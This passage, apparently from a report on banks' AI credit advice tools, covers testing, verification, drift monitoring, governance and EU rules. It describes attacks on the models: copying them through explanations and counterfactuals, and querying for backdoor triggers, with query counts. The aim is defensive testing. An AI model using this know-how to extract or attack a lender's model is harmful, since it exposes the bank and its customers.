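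Experiments show that the type of explanation matters. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied LIME and SHAP, two common methods for showing which inputs influenced a decision. They took an existing attack that uses these explanations to choose its next queries and replaced parts of it one at a time. They measured fidelity, the share of new cases in which the copied model and the original give the same answer.

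Knowing which inputs mattered most gave the attacker no overall advantage. Across six datasets and five types of model, changing the inputs ranked highest by SHAP was on average 0.16 percentage points less effective than changing random ones. For LIME, it was 0.64 points less effective. Neither difference was statistically significant.

LIME also divides each numerical input into ranges and reveals where they begin and end. These boundaries helped attackers by up to 41 percentage points. But by default they are quartiles of a dataset, and attackers who calculated them from their own data did equally well. Magara and colleagues then built an attack that used no explanations at all. On datasets with numerical inputs, its fidelity was 16.3 points higher than the existing attack's when the service withheld the boundaries, and 7 points higher when the service supplied them. A bank that left such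 details out of its explanations would make them less useful and gain little security.

This result doesn't contradict the calculation from the Bayreuth letter. Magara and colleagues' attacker used the explanations only to decide which inputs to change and never solved equations using the exact effect of each input. The attacker also saw probabilities, knew the type of model and made 100 to 1,000 queries. None of the datasets contained loan applications. On the closest one, US census data used to predict income, the boundaries made little difference.

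Counterfactual explanations reveal more. They state the smallest change that would have produced a different result, for instance "you would have received a recommendation with an income of 2,809 euros". This gives an exact point on the boundary, which would otherwise take about ten queries to find. If the bank adds that the applicant would also have qualified with a debt ratio of 0.24, the two statements determine the example tool's whole boundary.

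Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, proved that an attacker can also use counterfactuals to build a copy of a tree model that gives the same result as the original on every possible input. The attacker submits a profile from the middle of the range of possible applicants and asks for the nearest profile with a different result. The answer reveals a threshold, which divides the range into two parts. The attacker repeats the procedure in each part until all profiles in it get the same result. In tests on datasets that included German Credit and credit card defaults, this method copied single decision trees with far fewer queries than the previous exact attack.

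The proof assumes a service that always returns the nearest counterfactual and lets the attacker restrict the search to a chosen part of the range. Magara and colleagues point out that real explanation services rarely do this. The number of queries can also grow quickly, reaching about 322,000 in the worst case for a model with five inputs and ten thresholds on each.

### What the defences cost the consumer

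Coarser outputs protect her from the employer with the printout and make copying the model slower. *Robust Privacy* proposes a defence that gives the same answer to all sufficiently similar inputs, so that an attacker can't learn from small changes. But honest people learn from small changes too. If the example consumer pays off the purchase that costs her 120 euros a month, her estimated risk falls from 13.4 to 11.7 percent. A tool that shows only "10 to 15 percent" shows her no change, and she may conclude that paying off debt is pointless. The bank can avoid much of this problem by showing her the exact figure on screen and leaving it out of the printed or emailed record, though anyone can then use the on-screen figures to copy the model.

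Query limits stop attacks that need thousands of answers, such as copying a large tree model exactly. They do little to protect a logistic regression, because an honest consumer comparing loan amounts and terms may make more queries than the 29 an attacker needs. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. A strict limit would mainly hurt people with irregular incomes, who have good reason to try several figures, and couples deciding who should apply. A fairer rule would allow unlimited changes to the loan amount and terms and restrict only changes to personal facts such as income and debts.

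The bank can also choose explanations that reveal less about the model. In the example tool, the score does not depend on the loan amount or term, so a table of smaller or longer loans reveals nothing about the score's weights. The table is useful to someone whose budget can't cover the instalment, but it would not explain the refusal to the example consumer, who passed the affordability calculation and failed on the score.

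Keeping the model secret is a weak reason to deny a customer a better answer. Even if the tool never explains its advice, an outsider can copy a simple scoring model, or a more complex one with enough queries. The bank gains more by verifying income and debts before the tool gives advice than by withholding explanations.

Disclosure to a court or regulator keeps the formula from competitors and lets an expert check whether an explanation is true. The consumer can't do this herself, as the contradictory information from Dun & Bradstreet showed. According to Blasek, SCHUFA already discloses its method to the supervisory authority and has independent experts examine it. But the consumer must then rely on other people's judgement, and the process can be very slow. The woman in the Vienna case won her claim for an explanation in October 2019, in a decision that became final. She was still trying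 to enforce it when the European Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

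## Checking that the tool behaves as designed

A credit advice tool can fail even if nobody attacks it, because a programmer mixed up two fields or the bank wrote down the wrong rules. These failures need different checks. An implementation check compares the finished tool with its specification, the written statement of what it must and must not do. A suitability check compares the tool's advice with what is good for the consumer. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ tell banks to verify that the model follows its instructions, and the EDPB tells authorities to look for code reviews. Both are implementation checks, which a tool can pass while still recommending loans that people can't afford.

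### Did the bank build what it specified?

The example tool's short specification contains the questions, the budget calculation, the scoring formula with its three numbers, the 10 percent limit and the list of loans. In a code review, a programmer who did not write the code compares it with the specification line by line.

The most dangerous errors produce believable results. Suppose the bank trained its scoring model on net income, but the live form sends it gross income. The example consumer earns 3,600 euros before tax and takes home 2,400. With the gross figure, her debt ratio falls to 0.23 and her estimated risk falls from 13.4 to 4.0 percent, so the tool recommends the loan. Neither number looks odd, and tests of the scoring model alone would not reveal the mistake.

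Errors also arise when a bank moves a model from the software that trained it to the software that runs it. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026), which studies models that predict how the ground moves in an earthquake, describes two pitfalls with the boosted-tree software XGBoost. XGBoost stores the model's constant separately from the trees, so copying only the trees shifts every result. If the example model lost its constant of −1.0, the consumer's estimated risk would rise from 13.4 to 29.5 percent. XGBoost also uses 32-bit numbers, so a program that calculates more precisely may not match its results.

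The bank also has to make sure that customers use the version it approved. It can calculate a digital fingerprint of the approved model file and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the live server, since changing even one digit in the file changes the fingerprint. The product list, the lump sums for living costs and the language model's instructions need the same check.

The gross income error can occur even when the files match, because it arises in the data passed between components. To catch it, the bank can keep a few hundred complete applications with independently calculated results, run them through the live tool after every update, and compare the intermediate figures as well as the recommendation. If a supplier runs the language model on its own servers, the bank has no model file to fingerprint and depends on this test.

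Training is repeatable if another person can produce the same model from the stored data, code and settings. If they can't, someone may have corrected the data by hand or changed a setting without recording it. For a logistic regression, the original and retrained weights should agree to many decimal places. Some neural networks come out slightly different on different computers, so for these the bank should compare the original and retrained models' estimates for the same applicants.

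The bank also needs to record the starting value for any method that uses random numbers. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) point out in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* that training twice on the same data can produce one model that obeys a rule and another that breaks it. The bank therefore has to repeat its behaviour tests every time it retrains the model.

### Turning advice duties into testable statements

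The bank has to translate each duty into statements that are true or false for a particular conversation, because no program can test directly whether advice is in the consumer's best interests. The table gives examples for the running tool.

| Duty | Testable statement |
|---|---|
| Obtain enough information | If the consumer won't state her income or debts, the tool makes no recommendation |
| Consider her circumstances | Rewording an answer without changing its meaning leaves the recommendation unchanged |
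| Consider her needs | The loan does not run longer than the thing she buys will last |
| Recommend only what she can afford | No recommended instalment exceeds the amount left after her expenses |
| Make realistic assumptions about risks | If her job ends during the loan, the budget uses a lower income from that date |
| Warn about specific risks | If a loan ends with a large final payment, the tool asks how she will pay it and warns her if she doesn't know |
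| Say when no loan suits | For each test profile with no affordable loan, the tool advises against borrowing |

To write these statements, the bank must make choices that the law leaves open. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ consider a 20-year loan for a wedding contrary to the consumer's interests, but that doesn't settle whether the bank should cap such loans at three years or five. A credit broker they interviewed also objected to loans that take a consumer to the limit of her finances. The 24-month loan in the running example leaves the consumer 34 euros a month. It meets the affordability statement in the table but would fail if the bank required a reserve of 50 euros.

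The bank should test separately whether the tool can advise against borrowing. One consumer advocate in the Hamburg interviews said that such warnings never occur with standard products. A tool that learned from records of past advice would probably never give one either.

Other statements concern the scoring model, for example that higher income alone must never raise the estimated probability of default. This is a monotonicity rule, which means that when one input rises, the result may move in only one direction. Sharma and Wehrheim call it weak monotonicity if all other inputs stay the same. Their strong version lets the other inputs change, which makes no sense here because someone with a higher income and far higher debts may well be a greater risk. In the example tool, the tester has to hold debts constant in euros, since the debt ratio changes with income.

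A model can break such a rule even if its training data do not. Sharma and Wehrheim describe a decision tree trained on five bank customers. In the data, a longer current contract never goes with a smaller loan. But the tree offers someone with an income of 30,000 dollars a "high" loan if their contract length is 9 and only a "medium" loan if it is 10.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) states that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that US supervisory guidance requires models to be sound and explainable, and that monotonicity is a standard way to meet that requirement. Neither Article 15 of the AI Act nor the advice rules of the Consumer Credit Directive mention monotonicity. A European bank that requires it does so because the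 bank could hardly justify telling a customer that a pay rise had made her a worse credit risk.

### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

Nobody knows the example consumer's true probability of default, so a tester cannot check whether 13.4 percent is correct. Property testing avoids this problem by generating many random profiles and checking each result against a rule, such as the limit on instalments. Metamorphic testing compares two related results. The tester enters a profile, changes it in a known way, and checks how the result moves. For a change φ that should raise a patient's risk, such as adding ten years to their age, *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) gives the condition

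f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε

where f(x) is the estimate for the original record and ε is a small tolerance. For an increase in income the direction reverses, and the condition becomes f(φ(x)) ≤ f(x) + ε.

A language model needs some tolerance because its answers vary, while a fixed formula needs practically none. The size of the tolerance strongly affects the result. *JevBench* (2026) tested whether the probabilities from 21 models were consistent with each other, and the average score rose from 41.4 with a tolerance of 0.001 to 87.2 with a tolerance of 0.2. Its standard tolerance of 0.05 would be far too loose for the example tool, since an estimate could jump from 8 to 13 percent, crossing the limit for a recommendation, and still pass.

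A simple baseline that spreads probability evenly over the options scored higher than every model at every tolerance. A credit tool that gave everyone the same advice would also pass every rewording test. The bank therefore needs tests in which the advice must change when a relevant fact changes, such as a job that now ends in three months.

Suppose a tester tries 3,000 independent random pairs and finds no violation. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^3,000. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher. For a tool that advises 100,000 people a year, this still allows up to 100 violations a year. The estimate applies only if the random profiles resemble real customers.

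The result is very weak evidence of how the tool handles inputs that an attacker picks. Suppose a rule fails only for incomes between 2,490 and 2,500 euros combined with one particular loan purpose out of twenty. If the tester draws incomes evenly from 0 to 10,000 euros and purposes at random, one profile in 20,000 triggers the failure on average. A test of 3,000 such profiles would miss it 86 percent of the time, but a broker who found it could exploit it for every client.

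Testers can also search for violations more deliberately. Sharma and Wehrheim trained a decision tree to imitate the model under test, used a solver to find violations in the tree, and checked whether they also occurred in the real model. If none did, they retrained the tree with the model's new answers and searched again. The method requires no access to the model's internals, so a bank can use it on a model it has bought.

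A comparison of the method with two kinds of random testing used 90 models, built with nine training methods from ten datasets. The solver-guided tests found violations in 68 models. Adaptive random testing, which spreads its test cases widely, found them in 58, and ordinary property-based testing in 42. But random tests found violations in nine models that the solver-guided method missed, mostly because the tree imitated those models badly, so a bank should use both kinds of test.

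The solver-guided tests found violations in eight of the ten logistic regressions. A logistic regression with two outcomes is always monotone in each input, but overlapping inputs can give a weight the wrong sign. For a simple scoring formula, the bank can check for wrong signs by reading the weights.

### Building the rule into the model

A bank can also prevent violations during training. Boosted-tree software can reject any split on income that gives the higher incomes a higher risk, and keep later splits within limits that preserve the order. According to Tan, this has become the usual method in credit modelling.

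The guarantee can cover a whole chain of calculations if each step preserves the direction. In the example tool, higher monthly repayments raise the debt ratio, and a higher debt ratio raises the estimated risk. An input that does not move in one direction with the underlying debts breaks the chain. Tan notes that several credit bureau figures have this problem, such as the change in a borrower's balance or the number of months since the last missed payment. Models that follow the rule strictly have to leave these figures out, even though they are informative.

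Neural networks can have the same guarantee. If all the weights are zero or positive and no unit's output falls when its input rises, raising an input to the network can never lower its output. Higher income should reduce risk, so the developer enters income as a negative number. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) builds a more flexible network from such parts by taking maximums and minimums of their results, and proves that the whole network stays monotone.

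Monotonicity constraints reduce accuracy by widely varying amounts. Tan reports that in a companion study on artificial data, the constraint reduced the chance of ranking a pair correctly by less than 0.2 percentage points. Kumar found a much larger loss in the earthquake data, where constraints reduced the accuracy of an XGBoost model from 82.5 to 69.3 percent. The artificial data followed monotone rules by design, so the constraint ruled out few real patterns, while the unconstrained earthquake model had relied on patterns that broke the rules. Because the loss depends on the data, a bank has to measure it on its own loans.

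The finished model also needs checking. Sharma and Wehrheim trained ten models with monotonicity constraints in LightGBM, and two still violated the constraints. Only the solver-guided tests detected this. These results are for the 2020 software, but repeating the check takes little effort.

Even a perfect guarantee covers only the direction of each effect. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) warns that a monotone score can still make more errors for some groups than for others. A model that overestimated risk by 20 percentage points for all single mothers would satisfy the rule as long as its estimate fell when a mother's income rose.

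### Proving a rule for every input

Formal verification determines whether a finished model obeys a rule for every permitted input. It uses the same kind of reasoning as proofs that a small false answer cannot change a decision, but the rule can cover any behaviour that the bank can express mathematically.

Suppose the bank wants to prove that nobody who spends more than half of her income on debts gets a risk estimate below 10 percent, which corresponds to a z of about −2.20. An invented model adds a constant of −1.5 to the results of two trees:

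- Tree 1 gives −0.6 if the debt ratio is below 0.4. Otherwise it gives +0.5 for incomes below 4,000 euros and −0.2 for higher ones.
- Tree 2 gives +0.1 for less than five years in the current job and −0.6 for five years or more.

The solver receives the trees as nested if-then-else statements, the permitted range of each input, and the opposite of the rule, which is a debt ratio above 0.5 together with a z below −2.20. It then searches for a profile that meets all these conditions, and here it finds one. A consumer with 4,500 euros a month, a debt ratio of 0.55 and six years in her job has a z of −1.5 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −2.3, or 9.1 percent. If the −0.2 were 0, the lowest possible z would be −2.1, and the solver would report that no such profile exists, which would prove the rule.

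To check monotonicity, the solver compares two copies of the model whose inputs differ only in income. Kumar found a shortcut in which the solver checks the trees one at a time, because if every tree satisfies the monotonicity rule, so does their sum. A failure in one tree doesn't prove that the whole model fails, because the other trees may offset it.

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, searched for a related fault, a narrow range of inputs in which the result jumps one way and then back. A credit tool with such a glitch might refuse a consumer who earns 2,400 euros, recommend the loan at 2,410 and refuse again at 2,420. They found glitches in almost every model they examined. The table shows how large a model these methods can handle.

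| Study | Model | Rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | 100 trees, 5 levels deep, 4 inputs | Fixed limits, alone or in combination | Usually under 5 seconds |
| Kumar | The same size, trained with constraints | Monotone in one input | 480 seconds, or 0.6 seconds tree by tree |
| Chandra and colleagues | Up to 1,000 trees, 8 levels deep, hundreds of inputs | No glitches | Under about 1.5 hours in most cases |

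These sizes include many realistic scoring models, but the bank has to choose its solver carefully. Chandra and colleagues completed most searches with the commercial solver Gurobi. When they tried Z3, the solver Kumar used, it ran out of time on every input for ten of their fifteen models. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every model.

Kumar's results show why a bank should check a model even after building constraints into it. Of the four rules Kumar checked, one concerned monotonicity and the other three set fixed limits, such as predicting no ground movement where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. The unconstrained XGBoost model violated all four. The constrained one satisfied the monotonicity rule but violated the other three. None of the 33 versions Kumar trained satisfied all four rules with accuracy above 80 percent.

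Explanations of individual predictions did not reveal the problem. For one site that broke the groundwater rule, the explanation method SHAP ranked groundwater as the least important of the four inputs.

A credit tool avoids much of this conflict if ordinary code enforces the fixed limits, as it should anyway to contain prompt injection. The bank then needs the solver mainly for rules about how the score responds to its inputs. A proof holds only within the ranges given to the solver, so if the bank has proved a rule for incomes up to 10,000 euros, the tool should refer anyone who earns more to a human adviser.

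Neural networks are harder to verify. In a network with the common ReLU activation, each unit either passes on its input or returns zero. Such a network consists of linear pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. Wurm shows that checking such a network for monotonicity is as hard in the worst case as proving that small input changes can't alter its decision, and that the same solvers can do both. The problem is harder still for networks with smooth activations. Wurm therefore considers it reasonable to use networks that are monotone by construction.

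*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how the leading verification tools compete. Each tool receives a network, a rule and a time limit, and has to prove that the network follows the rule or produce a counterexample. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and scores zero for no answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs for a range of inputs. If the bounds are too wide to settle the question, it divides the range and tries again.

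The test problems include image recognition networks far larger than a scoring network with 28 inputs. But a typical problem concerns small changes to one image, while a bank's rule must hold for every possible applicant. If a bank runs such a tool and gets no answer, it has not proved its rule.

Even stating the rule for the chatbot is a problem, because a solver needs a mathematical definition of rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged, and none exists. The bank can therefore only test the chatbot with reworded conversations.

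### When the specification itself is wrong

A tool that correctly implements a bad specification passes every test described so far. Suppose the specification sets living costs at 700 euros for everyone, but a consumer with the running example's income, rent and debts spends 950 because her child's school is expensive. The tool calculates that she has 260 euros left when she has only 10, and a solver can still prove that no recommended instalment ever exceeds the calculated amount.

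People who judge the advice without relying on the specification can find such faults. The bank can write full descriptions of 200 consumers and ask three experienced advisers to recommend separately what each consumer should do. If the advisers disagree about a case, it may have no single right answer, and the bank should not count the tool's answer as an error. The bank can use the other cases to test every later version of the tool. These cases should include pairs that differ in one relevant fact, because a tool may ignore most of the information it asks for, as language models giving investment advice did.

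What counts as good advice depends on which advisers judge it. The consumer advocates in the Hamburg interviews said that banks typically offer low repayment rates, which mean longer loans and more interest, without explaining the alternatives. A panel of bank staff might approve the same advice from a tool, so the panel should include debt counsellors or consumer advice centres.

The bank should also report different kinds of error separately, since an unaffordable loan usually does more harm than an overcautious refusal. Suppose the panel advises against borrowing in 100 cases and the tool recommends a loan in 4 of them. The error rate is 4 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 percent.

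Reference cases start with tidy facts, but real consumers forget debts, misunderstand questions and change their minds. In mystery shopping, trained testers use the live tool as ordinary customers would. They follow a prepared profile, give some vague answers, correct others, and record what the tool shows them and when.

Mystery shopping can reveal failures that a test of the recommendation alone would miss. According to the Hamburg study, for example, consumers typically receive the required information on fees and the product range too late, with the contract documents. A mystery shopper would also notice if the tool correctly advised against a loan and then displayed a large "apply now" button. Invented people have no entry in a credit database, so the bank needs either test records or volunteers with real finances. If it uses volunteers, it must make sure the test doesn't affect their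 credit scores.

### Noticing when the world has changed

A tool that gave good advice at launch can become unreliable without any change to its code. Changes in the economy can cause this, and so can changes in how data reach the model. Nolte and colleagues mention a hospital that replaces its X-ray machine and gets images in a different format. In a credit tool, a new supplier of account data might categorize rent payments differently.

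The population stability index (PSI) measures how far today's applicants differ from those the bank used to develop the model. The bank divides them into bands and compares the shares:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants who were in band i when the tool was developed, and aᵢ is the share in that band today. The figures below are invented and use bands of estimated default risk.

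| Estimated risk | At development | Today | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 percent | 40 percent | 28 percent | 0.043 |
| 5 to 10 percent | 30 percent | 29 percent | 0.000 |
| 10 to 20 percent | 20 percent | 25 percent | 0.011 |
| Over 20 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent | 0.047 |

The total is 0.101. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher indicates a major shift. These thresholds don't depend on the number of applicants. Even if nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of new applicants. With ten bands and 100 applicants, that is 0.09, just below the threshold for investigation.

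The PSI also does not detect changes in how people with the same answers repay. If energy prices rise while incomes and debts stay the same, the PSI remains near zero but more borrowers default. To detect this, the bank has to compare estimates with outcomes. Suppose it granted 1,000 loans with an average estimated risk of 6 percent, and 80 borrowers defaulted instead of the expected 60. If defaults were independent, the number would typically vary by about 7.5 through chance, so a difference of 20 would be strong evidence that the estimates are too low. But a recession affects many borrowers at once, which makes large deviations more likely and the evidence somewhat weaker.

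The bank won't know the final result of a 24-month loan granted in January 2027 until 2029. Missed first instalments, returned direct debits and requests to defer payments give earlier warnings, though many borrowers who show these signs will recover.

Repayment is an incomplete measure of good advice, because a consumer may pay every instalment by running up an overdraft or going without heating. The bank can look for growing overdrafts, early refinancing and complaints, and ask a sample of borrowers a year later whether the loan still fits their budget.

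Giving the model economic data does not reliably solve the problem. Tan trained models on US mortgages from a boom and tested them on loans from the financial crisis, when the default rate differed by a factor of seven. Adding two public economic series as ordinary inputs made the models worse at ranking borrowers. Using the same series to adjust how the model weighted past behaviour improved the chance of ranking a pair of borrowers correctly, but the confirmed gain was only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The monotonicity guarantee held throughout because it does not depend on the economy, but it does not ensure that the estimates are accurate.

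### Deciding in advance what happens when a check fails

Fallback rules state what the tool does when it can no longer rely on part of its process. The bank should write them before launch, because switching off a popular sales channel is harder once it is earning money. For the example tool, they could be:

- If the credit database does not respond, the tool saves the answers and offers an appointment with an adviser. It does not continue with unverified debts.
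- If a profile lies outside the range that the bank has tested, a person takes over.
- If the PSI exceeds 0.1, an analyst investigates within a week. Above 0.25, the tool stops making recommendations to the affected group until someone has checked the estimates.
- If defaults clearly exceed the estimates, the bank lowers the risk limit immediately and retrains the model later.

The bank can use the outcome figures to calculate how far to lower the limit. A rise from 6 to 8 percent multiplies the odds of default by about 1.36. If this applies equally to all borrowers, someone with an estimate of 7.5 percent now has a true risk of about 10 percent, so 7.5 percent becomes the temporary limit. Some people who could afford a loan will not get a recommendation while this limit applies, and the bank should offer them a conversation with an adviser.

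Restoring the previous version of the model helps if an update caused the problem, but not if the cause is drift, because the older model was usually trained on even older loans. Human advisers can serve as a fallback only if the bank has enough of them, which is doubtful for a tool whose main purpose is to save their time. The bank should therefore rehearse a failure, for example by disconnecting the credit database during a test, and count how many consumers reach an adviser.

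## Who is responsible during design, change and use

A fallback rule works only if someone has the authority to switch the tool off while it is earning money. Before the project starts, the bank should therefore decide who makes each major decision about the model and who can independently challenge that decision.

*Guideline E-23*, on model risk, from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, provides a usable set of roles. An owner coordinates the model's development, release and monitoring. A developer designs it, a reviewer checks its soundness and performance, an approver authorises its use, and users rely on its results. One unit may own, develop and use a model, but reviewers should work independently of developers.

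### One model from proposal to withdrawal

The table applies these roles to the example tool, assuming a central institution develops it for 500 local banks. The table is a proposal, since neither the AI Act nor EU banking law prescribes these nine gates.

| Gate | Decision | Who decides | Who challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the tool only advises or also leads to a loan | Head of consumer lending, as owner | Compliance |
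| Data | Which loans and outside sources the developers may use | Manager responsible for the loan data | Data protection officer |
| Threat model | Which attackers to plan for, and how much success to tolerate | Owner | Security and fraud staff |
| Training | Which type of model and settings to use | Lead developer | Independent reviewer |
| Attack testing | Whether the results meet the limits | Independent reviewer | Outside testers |
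| Release | Whether consumers may use this version | Model risk committee, as approver | Risk control |
| Retraining | Whether a new version replaces the old one | Model risk committee | Independent reviewer |
| Incident | Whether to switch the tool off | Manager on duty | Risk control, afterwards |
| Withdrawal | When to stop and what to delete | Owner | Data protection officer and internal audit |

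The purpose gate catches projects that nobody thinks of as AI. BaFin's 2025 guidance on technology risks from AI, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, warns that ordinary software can become an AI system when it calls an outside model through a programming interface. A sales department might use an AI coding assistant to build a simple budget calculator and never notice that the calculator makes such a call. The EU's technology risk rules for banks apply equally to software from the sales department and the IT department.

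At the data gate, the data protection officer advises on the data but should not choose it, because the GDPR bars the officer from tasks that create a conflict of interest. If the manager overrules the officer, the manager should put the reasons in writing.

The owner should set a numerical limit in the threat model before anyone sees a test result. For example, out of 1,000 test profiles that should be advised against borrowing, at most 20 may get a recommendation to borrow because of false answers that the bank's checks would miss. If the reviewer later finds 31, the developers can make the tool verify income earlier, or the committee can accept the weakness in writing for a few months, but the owner can't simply raise the limit to 35.

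The reviewer has to know which model the developers have chosen before training starts, because that choice determines much of the later risk. A reviewer who learns a week before launch that the developers chose an easily poisoned random forest will find it hard to insist on another model.

The committee decides on each release, but the bank's top management remains responsible. Reviewers who can only comment will usually fail to delay a launch, so risk control should be able to stop a release until top management has heard its objection.

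Someone also has to represent the consumer. OSFI defines model risk as the risk of an adverse financial impact and says elsewhere that this risk could expose institutions to losses, although it lists customer impact among the factors for rating a model. A tool that recommends needlessly long loans may earn the bank more interest and cause it no loss. Compliance staff should therefore bring complaints and the views of debt counsellors into decisions about the tool's purpose and release.

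### What should trigger new attack tests

An annual test date is a useful minimum, but a tool can become vulnerable the day after a test.

| What changed | Why the old results may not hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers published a new attack | The bank has never tried it | The new attack, if it works on this type of model |
| The bank retrained the model | The model's weights and its traces of past borrowers are different | False answers, backdoors and membership inference |
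| The tool reads a new data source | Other people can supply text or figures | Prompt injection and poisoning |
| The tool shows users a new output | Each query reveals more | Model copying, inference of hidden attributes, and the search for useful lies |
| The bank dropped or delayed a check on applicants | They can falsify another answer | False answers |
| The supplier changed the language model | It may interpret the same text differently | Prompt injection and rewording |

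The bank is most likely to overlook a change to what the tool displays, because the model file stays the same. If a web designer replaces "not recommended" with "13.4 percent", someone can copy the example model from three answers instead of about 20. Changes to the results page therefore need the security team's approval.

One person should review research on new attacks every quarter and record which attacks apply. For example, an attack that adds a single forged loan record is urgent for a bank whose foundation model reads a live loan table, but it can wait until the next scheduled test if the bank uses a logistic regression.

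Retraining is also a poor trigger for testing a foundation model of this kind, since every new loan in the table can change its predictions without retraining. The bank needs to test such a model on a schedule and whenever the table changes by more than a set amount, for instance after the bank imports another bank's loans.

BaFin says unannounced changes to a supplier's model make testing particularly difficult. The bank can detect many of these changes by sending the same 200 conversations to the tool every morning. If about 6 recommendations normally differ between identical runs, 20 differences on one day are a strong sign that something has changed.

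Some changes, such as lowering the risk limit when defaults rise, are too urgent for a full test. The EU rules provide for emergency changes, but the bank still has to assess them and should name in advance who can approve them.

### What DORA requires and what BaFin adds

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU's law on technology risk in finance. BaFin states that most of the banks and insurers it supervises have to follow DORA's standard risk framework from 17 January 2025. Top management is ultimately responsible for technology risk and must know enough to judge it. At least once a year, the bank must review its risk framework and use independent testers to test the systems that support "critical or important functions".

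The detailed rules under DORA require that the people who approve a software change are not those who request it or carry it out. The bank must check source code for anomalies before it goes live. DORA's list of suitable tests includes vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. The list doesn't mention attacks specific to machine learning.

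BaFin's guidance fills this gap. It suggests that, depending on how critical the system is, a bank could:

- simulate attacks such as data poisoning and evasion
- run penetration tests aimed at the AI, for example in coordination with the cloud provider
- test the system under heavy load and with strongly altered data
- involve the manufacturer of a bought system in the tests and obtain evidence of them

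BaFin writes that banks must protect AI systems in use against adversarial attacks, model poisoning and inference attacks, and derives this from DORA's general duty of protection. But the guidance is voluntary and, in BaFin's own words, defines no supervisory expectations. Despite its title, the law firm Jones Day's summary, *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), also calls the guidance non-binding. A bank that skips the simulated attacks does not break a rule by that alone, though it may struggle to show that its protection works.

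The guidance also excludes the mathematical method behind the model and its validation. A bank could follow all the guidance and still have a scoring model that overestimates the risk of lending to single mothers. BaFin's detailed case study is about an assistant that helps employees write texts, so it gives little direct help with a chatbot that thousands of strangers can use.

DORA applies more strictly when a tool supports a critical or important function, which is defined by harm to the bank's finances, services and compliance with its licence conditions. A combined tool that handles most consumer loans would probably qualify. A standalone advice tool might not, because the bank could operate without it, even though wrong advice would hurt consumers just as much. A bank that relies on DORA's categories alone may therefore test the advice too little.

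### The BSI's test criteria

The *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), is a more specific starting point. It suggests methods and tools for testing the system itself and for checking documents. The catalogue has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, according to a page of the same name by the consultancy d-fine.

AI security and robustness is one of the areas the test criteria cover, according to the summary in iason's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025). It includes resistance to evasion, backdoors and model theft, and behaviour in unusual cases. The other areas range from ordinary IT security to fairness and human oversight. A questionnaire about the system narrows the criteria to those that apply, and a bank can then assess itself or hire an external auditor.

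Under the catalogue, the bank sets its own pass mark. In *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), a consultant at the security firm usd points out that the catalogue sets no specific methods, thresholds or testing processes. The BSI describes meeting the criteria only as a "possible contribution" to compliance with the AI Act. For the example tool, the catalogue would prompt the bank to test for evasion, but the bank would still have to choose and defend the limit of 20 successful evasions per 1,000 profiles.

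### Where the AI Act accepts existing bank governance

Under the AI Act, a bank that provides a high-risk system can satisfy most of the requirements for a quality management system by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. A bank that deploys such a system can meet its monitoring duty in the same way. Banks can also keep the system's logs and technical documentation with the records that financial law already requires.

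The exemption for quality management doesn't cover the risk management system, monitoring after release, or procedures for reporting serious incidents. The Act has no comparable exemption from Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A bank can run its attack tests within its existing risk process, but it can't use that process as a substitute for them.

In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision rules in the EU, published a comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* adds that the EBA focused on creditworthiness and credit scoring. The EBA concluded that the deployer's duties to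 monitor, keep logs and report incidents complement existing duties under banking law and DORA.

The EBA's finding of "no contradictions" means that a bank can obey both sets of rules at once. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* warns against misreading it to mean that obeying one set is enough.

### When someone else built the model

A local bank that uses a central institution's software cannot inspect the model's weights or training data, but under DORA it remains fully responsible for its own compliance. It can try some attacks through the normal interface and needs the developer's help to try others.

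| Risk | What the local bank can test through queries | What requires the model or its data |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | Whether altered test profiles get a recommendation | Proof that no small lie works |
| Prompt injection | Whether prepared documents change the result | Which customer records the language model can reach |
| Model copying | How many answers a working copy takes | An exact comparison of the copy with the original |
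| Backdoors | A limited number of possible triggers | A search of all small combinations |
| Membership inference | Its own loans, if it kept some out of training | A test of all borrowers in the training data |
| Reconstruction of records | Almost nothing | An attack on the model's files |

The difference between testing through the bank's interface and testing a copy of the model is largest for backdoors. A model with 28 inputs has about 26 million possible three-input triggers. Trying them all on one profile through the interface, at ten queries a second, would take about 30 days. With a copy of the model on their own computer, a tester might score a million profiles a second and finish in under half a minute.

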